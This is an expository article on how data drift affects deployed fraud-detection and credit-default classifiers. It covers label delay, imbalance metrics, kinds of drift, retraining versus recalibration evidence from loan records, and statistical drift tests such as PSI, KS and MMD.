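# Data drift in deployed financial classifiers: how it is detected and how models are updated

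## What a deployed financial classifier does and how its data changes

A classifier is a statistical model that sorts cases into classes. Financial classifiers usually have two classes, such as fraudulent and genuine payments, or borrowers who default and those who repay. Banks, lenders and payment companies fit these models to past cases with known outcomes, then use them to classify new cases before their outcomes are known. This works as long as the new cases resemble the old ones, but after a while they stop doing so because customers buy different things and fraudsters adopt new methods. Data drift is any change over time in the distribution of the data that a deployed model receives. Institutions respond by updating the model, either manually, with people testing and approving each new version, or continually, with software that changes the model in service as data arrives. Which works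 better depends a good deal on how payments or loans are scored and when their true outcomes become known.

### A card payment and its label

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe a system modelled on the one their industrial partner uses to screen card payments. The system first checks the card's status, balance and spending limit, which takes a few milliseconds. It then applies blocking rules, if-then statements that investigators write by hand to refuse the most obvious frauds. If a payment passes both steps, it goes through, and the system computes its features, the numbers that the classifier takes as input, such as the amount, the cardholder's average spending, the number of purchases made with the card that day and the locations of the most recent ones. From these the classifier computes a score, its estimate of the probability of fraud. The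 payments with the highest scores trigger alerts, and investigators ring the cardholders to ask whether they made the purchase. These calls are slow, so the researchers assumed in their experiments that investigators could check only 100 cards a day, in a stream of more than 75 million payments over three years.

In that system, a high score leads to a phone call about a payment that has already gone through. Other companies score a payment before deciding whether to let it through. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, scores each payment from 0 to 99. According to its documentation page *Transaction risk prevention*, a score of 65 or above means elevated risk and 75 or above means high risk, and by default Stripe blocks only the high-risk payments. It is now replacing this rule with separate models for different kinds of fraud. These cut-offs, called thresholds, can change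 without any change to the model. For example, one control described in Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* blocks more payments while a business is under attack, then returns to the usual threshold. Ant International, a payment company, instead limits its interventions to the 0.5% of payments with the highest scores (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *TRIDENT-Seq*).

Weeks may pass before anyone knows whether the score was right. Investigators answer quickly but check few payments. For the rest, the true outcome, or label, depends on a cardholder noticing a strange charge on a statement and disputing it. The card issuer then opens a formal dispute, or chargeback, which immediately reverses the payment, as Stripe's *Disputes and fraud* explains. The time limit for a fraud dispute on a Visa card is 120 days, according to ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack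 for Visa*. Payments that nobody disputes count as genuine after a set period, such as a month.

Han and colleagues measured this label delay, the time between a decision and the arrival of its true outcome, for payments made in April and May 2026. Of the fraud labels that had arrived by late October, about 66% came within 30 days, 86% within 60, 94% within 90 and 98% within 120. With similar delays, a company that labeled undisputed payments genuine after a month would mislabel about a third of its reported frauds until the disputes came in. The delay also means that a new model relies on old data. In an example from a talk on Stripe's fraud models published by InfoQ, the October payments used to validate a model are already two months old when it launches.

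Some labels never arrive, because a blocked payment cannot produce a chargeback and so nobody finds out whether the block was a mistake. This is known as the problem of selective labels, in which outcomes are visible only for cases that the system let through or an investigator checked. Ant International avoided it for eight weeks in 2026 by having three rival models score payments to small and medium-sized merchants without blocking any, then waiting for the chargebacks. Stripe alters the reported score on a small subset of payments so that it can measure its models and gather training data. Investigators' labels are also biased, since they cover payments that the current model already found suspicious. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reports that fraud investigations in general take weeks to months and that limited staff can cover only some of the cases. These gaps and biases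 matter a great deal when a company retrains its model on the labels it has.

After a lender scores and approves a loan application, a default may take a year or much longer to appear. Refused applicants leave no repayment record. Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026), in *Drift or Immaturity?*, used a seven-year horizon for American mortgages. Until a loan reaches the horizon, "no default" is a provisional label. A recent batch of loans therefore looks safer than it is, and a lender who compares it with older batches may conclude that risk is falling only because the newer loans have had less time to default.

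### Measuring a classifier when fraud is rare

Fraudulent payments are a tiny minority of all payments, which is known as class imbalance. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, gives a 2024 fraud rate of 0.033% by value and roughly 0.015% by number of payments for cards issued in the EU and its close neighbours. The rate was about 0.2% in the online payments that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied.

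If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, 100,000 payments include 200 frauds. A model that approves every payment would be right 99.8% of the time. A useful model might flag 500 payments, of which 120 are fraudulent.

| | Approve everything | Useful model |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 0 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Genuine payments flagged | 0 | 380 |
| Accuracy | 99.80% | 99.54% |
| Recall | 0% | 60% |
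| Precision | undefined | 24% |

The useless model has the higher accuracy, which is the share of all cases that a model gets right. Recall is the share of frauds that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged payments that are frauds. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, so either number means little without the other or the number of payments flagged.

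AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC covers the whole ranking, but a company acts only on the top. When Han and colleagues removed one term from the training of their model, AUC on a digital-wallet business rose from 91.6% to 93.4%, but recall among the top 0.5% of payments fell from 28.4% to 17.2%. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues prefer the precision of the day's alerts because investigators can check only a few.

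A classifier can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. A model is calibrated if, among cases to which it gives a 10% probability, about 10% turn out bad. Yin and colleagues trained default classifiers on provisional labels and examined their predictions for the six youngest years of loans. The predicted default rates were too low, with a typical error of 66% at the snapshots of 2006–2012 and 59% at those of 2013–2018. AUC was affected much less. It was 0.810 in the first period, against 0.854 for a model trained on the final outcomes, and 0.739 against 0.790 in the second. A lender who only ranks applicants could accept that loss of AUC, but the predicted default rates would be too inaccurate for deciding how much money to set aside for expected losses.

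### How the data changes

Write X for the features of a case and Y for its outcome. The joint distribution of the two splits into a product:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X) describes how often each kind of case turns up. P(Y|X) gives the probability of each outcome for a case with given features, which is what a classifier is meant to estimate. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, by Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express (2025), sorts drift by which factor changes.

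For example, a payment company might receive 10% of its payments from foreign cards and 90% from domestic cards. If 1% of foreign-card payments and 0.1% of domestic-card payments are fraudulent, the overall fraud rate is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.19%.

In the tourist season, the share of foreign cards doubles to 20%. This is covariate shift, in which P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. The overall fraud rate rises to 0.28%, but a foreign card is as risky as before, so any scores that were correct still are.

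Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). If thieves steal a batch of domestic card numbers, for example, the fraud rate on domestic cards might triple from 0.1% to 0.3%. The mix of cards would look the same, but the model would still estimate the risk of a domestic payment at 0.1%.

Label shift is a change in P(Y), the share of each outcome. It cannot happen alone, because P(Y) is the average of P(Y|X) over the cases that turn up, and both changes described above altered it. In the purest case, a gang doubles its output without changing its methods, so frauds look the same as before but are more common. By Bayes' rule, the odds of fraud double for every payment, whatever its features. The ranking and AUC therefore stay the same, but the predicted probabilities are now about half of what they should be. Strictly speaking, P(Y|X) has changed too, so this case is both label shift and concept drift.

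The terminology for drift is inconsistent. A table in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) matches up many competing terms, including "virtual drift" for a change in the inputs and "real drift" for a change in the relation between inputs and labels. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that some researchers reserve "data drift" for changes in P(X) alone. Tan and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution.

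Researchers also differ on whether covariate shift does harm. According to *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022), it does not degrade the model, though it can trigger false alarms and costly, unnecessary updates. Tan and colleagues think it can still raise the error rate. This seems right for any real model, because real models fit some kinds of case better than others. If business shifts towards the kinds a model fits badly, errors rise even though the true P(Y|X) has not changed. A company sees its inputs at once, but detecting a change in P(Y|X) typically requires labels, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) points out, and labels arrive late.

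Drifts also differ in speed. In the same framework, each drift has a start and an end, and its width is the time between them. Abrupt drift has a width at or near zero; Tan and colleagues cite the shock to stock prices in March 2020. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist for a time while the new one becomes more common. Incremental drift, which is closely related, passes through intermediate stages. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the example of fraudsters who move step by step from stolen cards to virtual cards and bots. Recurring drift brings back an old pattern, as holiday shopping does every year. Blips are short disturbances that don't affect later data and, according to *Spiking Neural Networks and Online Learning* (2019), require no adaptation.

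A broken data feed can look like any of these. In the mortgage records used by Yin and colleagues, a loan's recorded age reset whenever the lender modified the loan, so the records changed even though the borrowers had not. Three AI agents auditing the code found the fault, and the researchers then counted every loan's age from its first payment. At Stripe, an error sometimes stops the risk evaluation, and the payment goes through with its risk marked "unknown". Such faults need to be repaired, because retraining on the faulty data would teach the model the fault.

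### Two choices inside "manual or continual"

The phrase "manual or continual" conflates two decisions that can be made independently. The first is who or what decides on an update, which can be a person, a schedule, or a trigger such as a drift test or an error threshold. The second is whether to fit the model from scratch or update it incrementally. Fitting from scratch discards the old model and trains a new one on a chosen stretch of records. An incremental update adjusts the existing model with new records, which takes less computation but can make the model lose some of what it learned about older patterns.

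| Who or what decides | Fit from scratch | Adjust the existing model |
|---|---|---|
| A person | An analyst rebuilds a loan model after a yearly review | An engineer trains the current model on last month's chargebacks, tests it and approves it |
| A schedule | Software fits a new model every night | Software feeds each day's labels to the current model |
| A trigger | A drift alarm starts a complete refit | A drift alarm starts extra training on recent cases |

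The sliding-window classifier of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues belongs in the middle row on the left. Every day it trains a new random forest, a set of 100 decision trees, on recent labelled payments and discards the old one. This is continual updating because the model in service changes daily without anyone approving each change, even though each new model is trained from scratch. The engineer in the top row, by contrast, makes an incremental update under full manual control. Research papers often divide methods into "active" ones, which wait for a detected change, and "passive" ones, which update whenever new labels arrive. This division obscures the difference between refitting and incremental updating. Passive methods include both, so a good result for the group does not show which way of fitting produced it. Scheduled updates can also remain under human control, since software can fit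 a candidate model every month and put it into service only after someone approves it.

A new version can enter service in stages. In a shadow run, the new model scores live cases, but nobody acts on its scores. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes this as standard practice at large transaction processors. In a canary release, the new model decides a small share of live cases before it takes over the rest. A rollback restores the previous version after a bad update.

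Researchers rarely get to experiment on live payments, so much of the evidence on updating comes from time-ordered replay. They go through historical records in chronological order and, at each date, give the model only what the company knew by then. Shuffling the records would let a model be trained on March's frauds and tested on February's. Yin and colleagues used only outcomes dated up to each snapshot. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also simulated the investigators' feedback, so each classifier promptly received labels for the cards it had flagged and received labels for all other payments after a fixed delay. Replay still cannot recover the outcomes of payments that the old system blocked or show how fraudsters would react to the new model.

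Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed a label delay of 7 days in most of their experiments and 15 in some, whereas at Ant International about a third of the fraud labels took more than 30 days. Some of that difference may be real, since a card issuer hears from its customers before a payment company further down the payment chain does. But a replay with a short delay gives a frequently updated model fresher labels than it would get in many real systems, which probably makes frequent updating look more effective than it would be in those systems.

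## How much an unchanged model loses: evidence from historical loan records

To find out how quickly a model that predicts loan defaults gets worse, researchers train it on early loans and test it, without updating it, on loans from later years. Many use records from LendingClub, an American online lender that published data on its loans. The copy used in *The Challenger* (2025) covers 2007 to 2020 and contains 2,925,493 loans and 141 variables.

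### LendingClub loans from 2010 to 2018

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, used a smaller release of 1,347,681 loans from June 2007 to December 2018, about 20% of which defaulted. They trained boosted decision trees on the loans from before 2010, using ten features such as income, credit score and loan purpose, and then tested the model separately on each year from 2010 to 2018.

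The model was weak, with a mean AUC of 0.608, and its ranking gradually got worse after 2012. Its expected calibration error averaged 0.035, which means that when predictions were grouped into bins, the predicted and actual default rates differed by 3.5 percentage points on average. Rahman and Tabassum set their alarms at levels that the unchanged model crossed in about one year in five: an AUC of 0.566 or lower, which is little better than guessing, and a calibration error of 0.094 or higher.

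They compared leaving this model unchanged with three ways of maintaining it, including recalibration and retraining. Recalibration keeps the model's ranking, adjusts its probabilities to fit the previous year's outcomes, and costs 1 unit. Retraining fits a new model to the previous three years of loans and costs 5 units. Volatility is the average year-to-year change in AUC plus the change in calibration error.

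| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave unchanged | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Act on drift alarms | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

The last policy compares each year's features with those of recent years. If they have moved little, it does nothing. If they have moved moderately, it recalibrates the model, but only when the calibration error has also crossed its alarm level. If they have moved a lot, it retrains the model. Over nine years this policy retrained once and recalibrated twice. The single retraining raised AUC about three-fifths as much as yearly retraining did. At the stated prices, the retraining and two recalibrations cost 7 units. The reported cost of 12 probably includes the initial training, which was not counted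 for the unchanged model.

The low volatility that Rahman and Tabassum emphasize more is weak evidence, because a model that is equally bad every year has no volatility. The uncertainty intervals also overlap almost completely, at 0.026–0.069 for the alarm policy and 0.028–0.066 for yearly retraining. The researchers chose the drift thresholds from 69 candidate pairs using the same nine years, so the alarm policy's results benefited from hindsight. The retrained models also had an advantage, because the researchers assumed that all of a year's outcomes were known by the end of that year. A model for January 2015 could therefore learn which loans from December 2014 would eventually default.

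A bigger problem is that the retrained models learned from far more loans as well as newer ones, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap between 0.608 and 0.661 is due to the unchanged model's age. LendingClub made few loans before 2010. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), which monitors a model trained on 2008 loans, has only 4,716 loans for 2009 in its data. By 2013 there were more than 130,000 a year.

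### A stale model or a harder year

A model's performance can also fall because the new cases are harder to predict, in which case retraining won't help much. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, separate the two explanations with the temporal transfer ratio:

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

Here A(t, τ) is the accuracy at time τ of a model trained on data from time t. The denominator is the accuracy at time τ of a model trained on data from time τ, which stands in for the best achievable accuracy. The ratio is therefore the share of achievable accuracy that the old model keeps. It is capped at 1 if the old model beats the new one.

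Suppose a model trained on 2015 loans has an AUC of 0.70 on other loans from 2015, but only 0.63 on loans from 2018. If a model trained on 2018 loans reaches 0.70 in 2018, the ratio of the old model's AUC to the new model's is 0.63 / 0.70 = 0.90, and the old model is stale. If the new model reaches only 0.64, the ratio is 0.98. In that case, the 2018 loans were harder to classify, and retraining would have raised the AUC by only 0.01.

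When A is AUC, the ratio makes performance look slightly better than it is, because random guessing scores 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from both AUCs gives 0.13 / 0.20 = 0.65 for the stale model and 0.13 / 0.14 = 0.93 for the harder year. The adjusted ratio seems more useful for loans, where AUC is often below 0.7.

Iovine and colleagues tested their measure on images. On American school portraits, a model from around 1970 fell from 99% accuracy on its own period to 77% on later ones, but it still kept about 90% of the achievable accuracy. They also define a stability horizon, the longest time ahead at which the ratio still reaches a chosen level. On satellite images, with a level of 0.6, one model's horizon averaged 5.1 years. A lender could use such a horizon to plan retraining, but can only calculate it once the labels for the later years are in.

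Defaults are also harder to predict in some years than in others. In *DefaultGNN*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) predicted defaults among Korean firms from 2018 to 2023. For firms with no earlier default, boosted trees trained and tested within the same year had an AUC of about 0.65 in 2018 and 0.60 in 2021. If a 2018 model's AUC had fallen to 0.60 in 2021, it would have matched a model trained that year, so its age would not explain the drop. In a fraud example from *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), an unchanged model's F1, a combination of precision and recall, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four periods. Retrained models also declined, and their F1 stayed only 6.4–9.5% above the unchanged model's, so retraining recovered at most 0.02 of the 0.07 lost.

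### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, came close to measuring the transfer ratio on the same LendingClub release that Rahman and Tabassum used. They trained three types of model on 134,804 loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The models ranked the 2016 loans no worse than held-out loans from 2013. Boosted trees, for example, had an AUC of 0.652 on the 2013 loans and 0.659 on the 2016 loans. Models trained on 2016 loans had AUCs only 0.008–0.016 higher than the old ones. That makes the transfer ratio about 0.98, or 0.91 after subtracting 0.5 from each AUC. The three-year-old models were only slightly worse than new ones, which suggests that much of the gap in Rahman and Tabassum's experiment came from the small early training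 set.

The predicted probabilities held up less well. The recorded default rate rose from 15.6% in 2013 to 23.3% in 2016, and the old models' calibration error was 0.071–0.081. Shoeibi and colleagues then multiplied every borrower's predicted odds of default by the same factor, about 1.6, so that the average prediction matched the 2016 default rate. This turned a predicted 10% into roughly 15% and reduced the calibration error to 0.005–0.029. A lender could not have made exactly this correction in 2016, because it requires the final default rate for that year's loans.

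The audit was meant to detect supervision drift, the researchers' term for a change in the relation between borrowers' features and recorded defaults. Because a recorded default is only a proxy for a borrower's creditworthiness, supervision drift is concept drift seen through an imperfect label. The researchers kept the definition of default fixed throughout, but they were concerned that lenders would misread the evidence. A lender watching only AUC would have noticed nothing wrong in 2016. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, worsened, rising by 0.047–0.049, and a lender watching it might have taken the rise as proof that borrowers now behaved differently.

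The higher default rate explains most of that rise. A model that predicts the default rate p for every borrower has a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.132 at the 2013 rate and 0.179 at the 2016 rate. The score therefore rises by 0.047 even if the ranking of borrowers by risk stays the same. Shoeibi and colleagues interpret this pattern as a shift in the base rate, following rules they had fixed in advance, and suggest testing a recalibration before any retraining.

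The audit could still have missed some concept drift. To test its sensitivity, the researchers altered the 2016 labels according to borrowers' debt and credit scores. Only the largest alteration, which changed 9.2% of the labels, showed up clearly, and only with random forests.

They also could not tell whether the borrowers of 2016 really were riskier, because the release leaves out loans that borrowers were still repaying. Suppose that of 1,000 recent loans, 100 have defaulted, 300 have been repaid early and 600 are still being repaid. If 50 of those 600 default later, the true default rate is 15%. Leaving out the unfinished loans gives a rate of 100 / 400 = 25%, while counting them as good gives 10%. Either choice makes the label mean something different for new loans than for old ones, and someone comparing the years could easily mistake this for concept drift.

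### Other lenders and the mortgage crisis

Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025), in *PDx*, compared unchanged models across three lending programmes. AUC fell by 4% on LendingClub loans, by 7% on US Small Business Administration loans and by 16% at an Indian lender that finances two-wheelers. They also compared these models with ones they kept up to date. By the twelfth period, the unchanged model had an AUC of 0.679 on LendingClub loans, against 0.701 for the updated one. On the small-business loans, the unchanged model had an AUC of 0.889, against 0.948 for the updated one. The small-business scores are strangely high for default prediction, and some feature may have given away the outcome. The Indian results are harder to use because the two reported AUCs, 0.599 and 0.725, don't fit the reported improvement of 3.1%.

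Mortgages provide a much harsher test. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, followed loans in the records of Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company. The share that fell at least 90 days behind within a two-year window was 1.3% for loans made in 2004, 9.8% for 2007 and 0.4% for 2010. When the training data ended in 2005, changing only the random seed moved a baseline model's AUC on the crisis loans by 0.014. Small differences between models tested on a crisis therefore deserve some suspicion unless the researchers repeated the training.

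Tan's experiments also suggest that a model can be designed to degrade less over time. Adding unemployment and house prices as ordinary inputs made the crisis predictions slightly worse. Using them instead to control how the model weighted each borrower's payment history raised AUC by 0.015–0.021, and by 0.006–0.013 in a replication on loans from Freddie Mac, a similar company.

Yin and colleagues show how much waiting for final outcomes can reduce a model's AUC. They trained mortgage models only on loans old enough to have completed the seven-year horizon, then compared them with models also trained on recent loans with their final outcomes. For the 2006–2012 snapshots, the AUC was 0.735 without the recent loans and 0.854 with them. For the 2013–2018 snapshots, it was 0.777 without and 0.790 with.

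In the table, the rows for Rahman and Tabassum and for Amed and colleagues only approximate the transfer ratio, because their newer models were also trained on somewhat older loans.

| Comparison | Old model's AUC | Newer model's AUC | Ratio | Ratio after subtracting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, mortgages, 2006–2012 | 0.735 | 0.854 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Yin and colleagues, mortgages, 2013–2018 | 0.777 | 0.790 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
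| Rahman and Tabassum, LendingClub, 2010–2018 | 0.608 | 0.661 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Shoeibi and colleagues, LendingClub, 2013 to 2016 | about 0.64 | about 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Amed and colleagues, LendingClub | 0.679 | 0.701 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Amed and colleagues, small-business loans | 0.889 | 0.948 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The losses in ranking are modest, except during the crisis and for the model trained on very few loans, but the calibration errors are large. The mortgage models trained on old loans predicted default rates that were typically wrong by 78% in 2006–2012 and by 116% in 2013–2018. An error above 100% can only be an overestimate, so in the calmer second period these models typically predicted more than twice as many defaults as occurred, even though they ranked borrowers nearly as well as the newer models did.

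The loss also depends on the type of model. When Kim and colleagues trained models on 2018 data and tested them on data from the next five years, boosted trees lost more of their same-year performance than a neural network that also used data on which firms traded with each other.

### Tracing a fall in separation to its cause

To calculate a transfer ratio, a lender has to train a second model on the new loans. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) proposes reweighting old records instead, to estimate how well the existing model would have done with today's applicants. Wang, a model validator at Citigroup, built the method around the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which many lenders use to monitor their models. KS is the largest gap, at any score, between the share of defaulters and the share of good borrowers who score at or below it. It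 is 0% if the two groups have the same distribution of scores and 100% if the scores separate them completely.

In **Step 1**, the lender checks that the fall in KS is real by resampling the old and new loans many times and computing a 95% interval for the percentage change. The lender continues only if the whole interval is below a threshold, which Wang set at −20%. In one simulated case, KS fell by 20.5% but the interval extended above −20%, so the lender would monitor the model more closely instead of diagnosing the fall.

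In **Step 2**, the lender checks whether a change in product mix explains the fall in KS. It sets aside products that exist in only one of the two periods, then reweights the old loans to match the current product shares. In one simulation, the shares of two products changed from 70:30 to 30:70, and KS fell from 59.8% to 45.8%. Each old loan was given a weight of 30/70 if its product was shrinking and 70/30 if its product was growing. After reweighting, only a 1.5% fall was left to explain, and the diagnosis stopped. In another simulation, the shares stayed the same but the model separated borrowers less well within each product. Reweighting could not account for this, so a fall of 47.2% was left to explain in the next step.

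**Step 3** tests for covariate shift. A second classifier is trained to distinguish old loans from new ones by their features. If it gives an old loan a probability p of being new, that loan gets the weight p / (1 − p), assuming the two samples are the same size. An old loan with p = 0.8 counts four times. Wang simulated a high-risk group that grew from 35% to 75% of borrowers, which cut KS from 51.3% to 21.5%. The reweighted old loans had a KS of 20.7%, so covariate shift explained the whole fall. In a second simulation, the features stayed the same while KS fell from 74.6% to 27.3%. The reweighted old loans had a KS of 75.4%, so covariate shift did not explain that fall.

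In **Step 4**, the lender attributes whatever remains to the model. The cause may be concept drift or a pattern the model never captured, and the lender may have to recalibrate or rebuild the model. However, recalibration that preserves the ranking cannot raise KS, so it would not fix the problem that started the investigation.

Wang tested the method only on simulated data. In the simulation where the features did not change, the classifier in Step 3 scored an AUC of 0.644 when it should have scored near 0.5. On real loans, a validator could mistake such a score for a mild covariate shift. Real deterioration can also fall short of the threshold in Step 1. In a simulation with several causes at once, KS fell by 16.5%, of which 7.1 points came from worse separation within products, but a lender applying the −20% rule would not have investigated. The method would also have missed the problem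 that Shoeibi and colleagues found, which left the ranking intact.

### What the records leave out

Much of this research relies on LendingClub data, so several studies that agree may only be describing the same company. LendingClub made online personal loans and grew from a few thousand loans a year to hundreds of thousands, so findings from its loans may be a poor guide to a bank with a stable mortgage business.

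Most of these records also cover only granted loans, so a change in approval policy can distort the comparison between years. If a lender starts refusing its riskiest applicants, the remaining borrowers are more alike and harder to rank, so AUC falls even if the model is no worse than before.

The newest loans are the most relevant to drift and have the least reliable labels. In the LendingClub data behind *CredWise* (2026), the default rate falls from 23.12% for 2017 to 15.75% for 2018, and the number of loans drops from 169,300 to 56,311. Unfinished loans may well account for much of both changes. Yin and colleagues correct for this by using older loans to estimate what share of defaults has usually appeared by a given loan age. In a replication on 1.37 million small-business loans, the correction cut the error in predicted default rates by 73%. It assumes that new loans default at the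 same pace as old ones, and on mortgages during the crisis it removed only 18–42% of the error.

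## How drift tests work and what they cannot detect

A lender using a model has to wait for loan outcomes before it can measure how much the model's performance has declined, whereas researchers studying historical loans already have the outcomes on record. If the lender approves 100 customers with an average predicted default probability of 5%, it expects about five defaults within a year, but it can count them only when the year is over. In the meantime, banks compare the features of current customers with those of the customers whose data they used to build the model, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). A payment company can do the same while it waits for chargebacks.

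### Comparing old inputs with new ones

Banks mostly make this comparison with the population stability index, or PSI. An analyst sorts a feature, or the model's scores, into bins and works out each bin's share of the cases. If a bin's share is e in the reference data and a in the current data, then

PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a / e)

Suppose 50% of a lender's applicants used to have low debts, 30% medium and 20% high, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. The low-debt bin adds (0.40 − 0.50) · ln(0.40 / 0.50) = 0.022, the medium bin adds nothing, and the high-debt bin adds (0.30 − 0.20) · ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.041. The PSI is the sum, 0.063. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another. A change of ten percentage points adds more to the PSI in a small bin than in a large one.

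By convention, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, and one of 0.25 or more means the lender should act. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces both thresholds to an example in a 1994 work on credit scoring, which did not relate them to sample size. Empty bins are also a problem, because they make the logarithm in the PSI formula infinite. Analysts set the term to zero or merge the bin with its neighbour, according to *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026). Either fix can hide a large change, such as the disappearance of a whole type of customer.

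The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. It applies the KS statistic, which lenders use to compare the scores of defaulters and good borrowers, to the old and new values of one feature. If F(x) is the share of a sample's cases at or below x, the statistic is

D = max |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|

In the debt example, the cumulative shares changed from 50%, 80% and 100% to 40%, 70% and 100%, so D is 0.10. For a continuous feature, a test with a 5% false alarm rate signals drift when D exceeds about 1.36 · √(1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the sizes of the old and new samples. This threshold is 0.19 with 100 cases in each sample and 0.061 with 1,000. For binned data, these thresholds are only a rough guide because the distribution of D then depends on the reference shares.

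PSI and KS usually examine one feature at a time, so they can miss a change in how features combine. Suppose an online shop records whether each card is foreign and whether each delivery address is foreign. In the old data, the card and address are both domestic in half the payments and both foreign in the other half. In the new data, half the payments have a domestic card and a foreign address, and the other half have a foreign card and a domestic address. Half the cards and half the addresses are still foreign, so PSI and the KS statistic D are zero for both features, even though neither of the new combinations appeared in the old data.

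Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases. It relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are. A common choice is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 as they move apart. If x and x′ are old cases and y and y′ are new ones, then

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

If nothing has changed, old cases are on average as similar to new cases as they are to each other, so MMD² is close to zero. In the shop example, suppose "domestic" is coded as 0, "foreign" as 1, and σ is 1. Two old payments are identical half the time and differ in both features the other half, so their average similarity is 0.684. Two new payments have the same average similarity. An old and a new payment always differ in exactly one feature, so their similarity is 0.607. MMD² is therefore 0.684 + 0.684 − 2 × 0.607, or about 0.155.

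To decide whether such a value is too large to be due to chance, the analyst pools the two samples, splits the pool at random many times and recalculates MMD² for each split. If the original value exceeds 95% of those from the random splits, the test signals drift. The result depends heavily on σ. With σ = 10, the shop's MMD² would be only 0.000025, which random variation could easily hide in samples of a few hundred. The calculation is also slow. With 100,000 old and 100,000 new payments, the last term alone covers ten billion pairs. Tan and colleagues shorten the calculation by comparing the data in batches.

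Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, then measure its AUC on cases held back from training. Wang uses such a classifier to weight old loans. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, uses logistic regression and raises an alarm at an AUC of 0.6. The result depends on the type of classifier. Logistic regression adds up the separate effects of the features, so its AUC in the shop example is exactly 0.5 unless the analyst supplies a combined feature. A decision tree can check the card and then the address, so it would reach an AUC of 1. The test can also raise false alarms. Wang's classifier reached an AUC of 0.644 on unchanged features, which would have set off Singh's alarm.

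### Sample size, many features and false alarms

Two samples from the same population differ a little, so PSI is above zero even when nothing has changed. For small differences, each bin's term, (a − e) · ln(a / e), is close to (a − e)² / e. If a bin's true share is e and the samples have sizes n and m, a − e has a variance of e(1 − e)(1/n + 1/m). Dividing by e gives the bin's average contribution to PSI, which is about (1 − e)(1/n + 1/m). The shares sum to 1, so with B bins the average PSI is about (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m).

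The whole distribution follows the same pattern. Without drift, PSI behaves approximately like (1/n + 1/m) times a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, a result that Ba credits to Yurdakul and Naranjo. For ten bins and two samples of equal size, the approximation gives these values:

| Cases in each sample | Average PSI without drift | Limit for 5% false alarms | Chance that PSI reaches 0.10 | Chance that PSI reaches 0.25 |
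|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.338 | 83% | 19% |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.169 | 35% | 0.3% |
| 400 | 0.045 | 0.085 | 2% | almost 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000018 | 0.000034 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

A small lender that uses the conventional limits will often investigate shifts that are only sampling noise. The approximation understates how often this happens when bins contain few cases. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 from an unchanged population whose true share in each bin was known. PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of the samples with ten bins, where the approximation predicts 19%, and in only 2% with five bins.

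The formula also depends on the reference data. If the reference shares are known exactly, or come from a far larger sample, the 1/n term disappears. Potgieter and colleagues treat the reference as fixed because the old and current samples often overlap, which breaks the assumption that the two samples are independent. Ba warns against dropping the term when the reference shares are estimated from a sample of similar size. With five bins and equal samples, dropping it raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 31.5%.

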